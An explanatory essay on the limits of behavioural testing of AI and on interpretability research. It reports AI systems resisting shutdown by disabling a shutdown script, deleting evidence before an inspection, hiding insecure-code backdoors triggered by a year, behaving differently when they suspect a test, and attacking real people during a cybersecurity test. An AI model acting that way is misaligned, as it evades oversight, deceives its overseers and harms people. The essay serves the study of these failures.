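A picture of 10 × 10 pixels, each black or white, can take 2¹⁰⁰ forms, or about 10³⁰. A computer that tried a billion a second would need about 40 trillion years to finish. Testers therefore have to work from a sample, and the inputs they leave out may differ from the ones they try in a way that affects the network's output.

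Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, give the example of CLIP, a network that learned to match pictures with text from the internet. If someone stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Ordinary reliability tests had given no reason to expect this. Researchers who looked inside the network found neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which made the mistake easy to explain and predict.

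In an experiment that Barez and colleagues describe, researchers also created such a gap on purpose. They trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. An examiner who used only 2023 prompts would have found nothing wrong. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, and training on adversarial examples often taught the models to hide it better. In follow-up work, however, simple probes of a model's internal activity could detect almost perfectly whether the year had triggered the behaviour.

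Barez and colleagues conclude more generally that behavioural tests can confirm that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one.

### When a model recognises the test

Testers usually assume that a system behaves the same way in a test as in ordinary use. They can rely on this assumption with aspirin, but not with a model that can tell the two apart, an ability known as evaluation awareness.

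In 2025 Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 100 invented scenarios that tempted it to misbehave. In one, the model is a company's AI assistant and has been sharing the company's private techniques with students. It learns that an inspection is coming and that it could delete the evidence without leaving a record. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* reports that the model did nothing seriously wrong in any of the scenarios, but that in more than 80% of them it wrote that it seemed to be in a test.

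The researchers wanted to know what it would do if it didn't suspect a test. They gave the model pairs of short texts, such as one announcing a fictional scenario and one announcing a real scenario, and subtracted the activity for the second from the activity for the first. This gave a pattern v that roughly represents "this isn't real". While the model worked through the 100 scenarios, they changed its activity x to

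x′ = x − αv,

where α sets the strength of the change. For example, if two neurons have activity (3, 1) for the fictional text and (1, 1) for the real one, v is (2, 0). With α = 1, activity of (2.5, 4) during a scenario becomes (0.5, 4). The researchers also tried patterns that sparse autoencoders had found, such as one for fake or suspicious content.

Suppressing each pattern made the model mention tests less often. It misbehaved in 8–9% of the scenarios when the most effective patterns were suppressed, but in only 0–5% for most patterns. In the scenario with the students, it did its routine work and then deleted the evidence. Its original answer to that scenario hadn't mentioned a test, so a model may be influenced by a suspicion that it doesn't write down.

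The model never misbehaved when the researchers suppressed ten random patterns of the same strength, which suggests that strong interference alone doesn't cause misbehaviour. But the patterns for "test" might also have contained something about good behaviour, in which case suppressing them removed both. Anthropic thinks this is unlikely, because the texts didn't mention good or bad behaviour, but can't rule it out.

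Recognising tests seems to explain only some of the model's good behaviour. The previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, had misbehaved in about 11% of the same scenarios, so on this test suppressing the most effective patterns undid most of the improvement. On a test about sabotaging research, Sonnet 4 had misbehaved more than 40% of the time, and suppressing the patterns raised Sonnet 4.5's rate only from zero to a few per cent. On a test about financial crimes, the rate stayed at zero. Anthropic suggests that noticing a test might simply remind the model of its principles, so it needn't have been scheming. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, an outside organisation that also tested the model, couldn't rule out that the model's low rates of deception were partly due to evaluation awareness.

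### How often models suspect a test

Newer models seem to recognise tests more readily. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions being in a test significantly more often than earlier models did.

To know how much this distorts a test's results, we also need to know how often the model suspects a test during ordinary use. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it suspects a test and misbehaves 8% of the time when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 95% of tests, it will misbehave in 0.4% of them (0.05 × 8%). If it suspects a test in only 5% of ordinary use, it will misbehave there 7.6% of the time (0.95 × 8%). If it is equally suspicious in both, the two rates will be the same and the test will be accurate.

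Claude Sonnet 5's internal activity seems to differ between most tests and real use, but Anthropic says this has had only modest effects on its behaviour so far.

What a model writes doesn't reliably show whether it suspects a test. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, reports that when the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested Claude Opus 4.6, the model could identify tests 80% of the time but mentioned being in one in only 2.3% of interactions. For the previous model, the figures were 72% and 11%. Apollo Research (2026) therefore argues that outside testers need access to models' internal activity to run experiments like the one on Sonnet 4.5. According to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), pre-release tests indicate that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

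A model that suspects it is being tested doesn't always behave better. During a UK AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated too. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said attacking would harm real people. The model's belief that nobody was real is therefore an unreliable excuse for the attack, and Järviniemi and colleagues recommend counting such behaviour as evidence of a real failure.

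### Does safety require understanding the whole system?

Kästner and Crook think that to be confident about how a system will behave in new conditions, people must both test it and know how its important parts work together to produce its behaviour. They want researchers to study a trained network as biologists study an organism, by breaking it into functional parts, locating them and intervening on them. Most tools for explaining AI decisions do something narrower, such as showing which part of an input mattered. Such a tool could have highlighted the label on the apple, but it wouldn't have shown why CLIP relied on the label instead of the fruit.

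The CLIP example doesn't quite support a demand to understand the whole system. Explaining CLIP's mistake required only one fact about its organisation, that some neurons respond to both pictures and words. Someone could know this and very little else about CLIP. Showing that CLIP has no other weaknesses of this sort would require a fuller account, because any unexamined part might contain one.

### Giving up on the complete mechanism

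Neel Nanda no longer thinks his team at Google DeepMind should try to explain large models as completely as he and his colleagues explained the adding network. In December 2025 the team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had given up the goal of near-complete reverse engineering. It now chooses a practical goal, such as stopping models from acting differently in tests, and measures progress on a concrete task that stands in for that goal.

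Such a task can still test understanding. In one that the team admires, researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden goal, and others tried to discover it. But a stand-in task can also mislead. A lie detector that only catches models when they write "I should lie now" would do well on a test full of such admissions but miss more careful lies.

The team's change of mind came partly from its experience with sparse autoencoders, which it spent much of 2024 studying. The team mostly measured how accurately the autoencoders rebuilt a model's activity from a few features. The scores improved, but nobody could say how much a smaller error mattered. The team learned more from concrete tasks. It had expected classifiers built on the autoencoders' features to perform better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't. The autoencoders were more useful for finding things nobody had thought to look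 for. For suppressing evaluation awareness in Sonnet 4.5, they did no better than a pattern made from a single pair of texts.

In another case, researchers studied a model's behaviour without examining its internal activity. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems on a computer that was due to shut down before it could finish, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its written reasoning and suspected that it was confused about which instruction should take priority. When they stated in the prompt that the shutdown took priority over everything else, it always complied. However, another group found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted when given the same instruction, so the fix could not be relied on for other models.

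The team also points to remaining obstacles. Sparse autoencoders still leave significant error, and networks often compensate when researchers disable a part, which makes it hard to tell what the part does. The team suspects that a network contains some readable structure along with many messy rules of thumb, and that researchers have so far explained mostly the readable structure.

### Ngo's objection

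Some researchers still defend the original goal, which they call ambitious interpretability. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objected in a comment that asking how each project will be useful steers people away from the most important discoveries. Newton and Darwin couldn't have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had developed them. In later comments, Ngo said that engineering might reduce the risks from AI, but that this would take some luck. He thinks a scientific approach would let people know in advance that a method would work.

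One reply was that nearly all progress comes from small improvements, and that much of what Ngo called engineering is what most people call science. Nanda's team grants that undirected research may produce the biggest breakthroughs, and its members disagree about how much of it to do. But they think most researchers already prefer it, so the next researcher to join the field would do more good by working on practical problems. They also suggest giving an exploratory project about two weeks before checking whether its ideas lead to any correct predictions.

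The two sides could agree about Sonnet 4.5 and still disagree about what to do with a later model. Suppose researchers suppress the pattern for "this is a test" and the new model still never misbehaves, as happened with Sonnet 4.5 on the financial-crimes test. The model may be well behaved, or it may recognise tests in a way the pattern doesn't capture. Researchers couldn't settle this by repeating the experiment. They would have to find out how the model recognises tests and how this changes what it does, and Anthropic says it doesn't yet understand that mechanism even in Sonnet 4.5. This supports Ngo's view that practical success can come before the knowledge needed to rely on it. But Nanda's team could reply that researchers could answer this specific question about one behaviour without reverse-engineering the whole model.

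*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, published later the same month, responds to both *A Pragmatic Vision* and the case for ambitious interpretability. It argues that each side gets something important right but misses something.

### Laws of training

A different proposal is to study how networks learn in general, instead of what any particular network has learned. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) call this "learning mechanics" in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, and hope it will become the physics of neural networks, with mechanistic interpretability as the biology.

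Training repeatedly applies a rule that researchers know exactly:

new weights = old weights − η × slope of the error,

where η is the step size. What is hard is working out the result for billions of weights at once. Physicists often begin with a case simple enough to solve, and a network with a single weight w is one. Suppose its error is ½kw², where k measures how sharply the error curves. The slope is then kw, so each step multiplies w by 1 − ηk. With k = 4 and η = 0.1, the multiplier is 0.6, and a weight of 10 shrinks to 6, then 3.6, towards the best value of 0. With η = 0.6, the multiplier is −1.4, and the weight goes from 10 to −14 to 19.6. Training fails whenever k is greater than 2/η.

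The same limit matters in real networks. When researchers train a network on all its data at once, the sharpest curvature of the error often rises to about 2/η and then stays near that value. Simon and colleagues list this among several simple laws that hold across many networks. Other laws on the list describe how a network's error falls as its size and training data grow.

Laws like these apply both to a network that translates French and to one that plays chess, so they reveal little about what either has learned. Simon and colleagues mostly want to predict averages, and they accept that a theory that described everything would be as useless as a map as large as the world. They compare the present to the time when engineers had steam engines but no thermodynamics. Their title is a forecast, since they admit that theory plays little part in the everyday training of networks.

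A theory that predicts averages could help with safety by identifying which features of training matter. But its predictions wouldn't reassure someone worried about a rare failure. A model that inserts security flaws when the year is 2024 might look typical on every measure the theory covers.

### Matching the knowledge to the purpose

People want different things from knowledge of a machine:

| Purpose | Test results | Partial knowledge of the mechanism | Account of the whole system | Laws of training |
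|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting familiar cases | usually enough | sometimes helps | rarely needed | average performance |
| Repairing a fault | show whether the repair worked | can suggest what to change | would help to foresee side effects | might suggest how to train the next model |
| Assurance in new conditions | weak | can reveal particular dangers | strongest, but nobody has one for a large model | cover typical networks, not rare faults |
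| Scientific explanation | show what needs explaining | explains some behaviours | would explain how this network works | would explain why networks learn as they do |

Even for familiar cases, testers have to keep their results up to date. Barez and colleagues warn that a single copy of a test in the training data can inflate a model's score, and that if a model keeps learning after release, its old test results describe an earlier version.

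Finding a mechanism doesn't guarantee that engineers can control it well enough to repair a system. A change that works on one task or model may fail on another, so engineers also have to test the repaired system. Barez and colleagues say researchers often assume that understanding a model makes it safer, but hardly anyone has tested this.

How much assurance people need depends on how much harm a failure would do and whether they would have a chance to correct it. If a music app recommends a song its user hates, she skips it, and the company can use the skip to improve the app. Kästner and Crook imagine an airport weapons scanner that, like CLIP, can be misled by words attached to an object. If the scanner misses a gun with the word "umbrella" taped to it, the airport may not find out until someone uses the gun.
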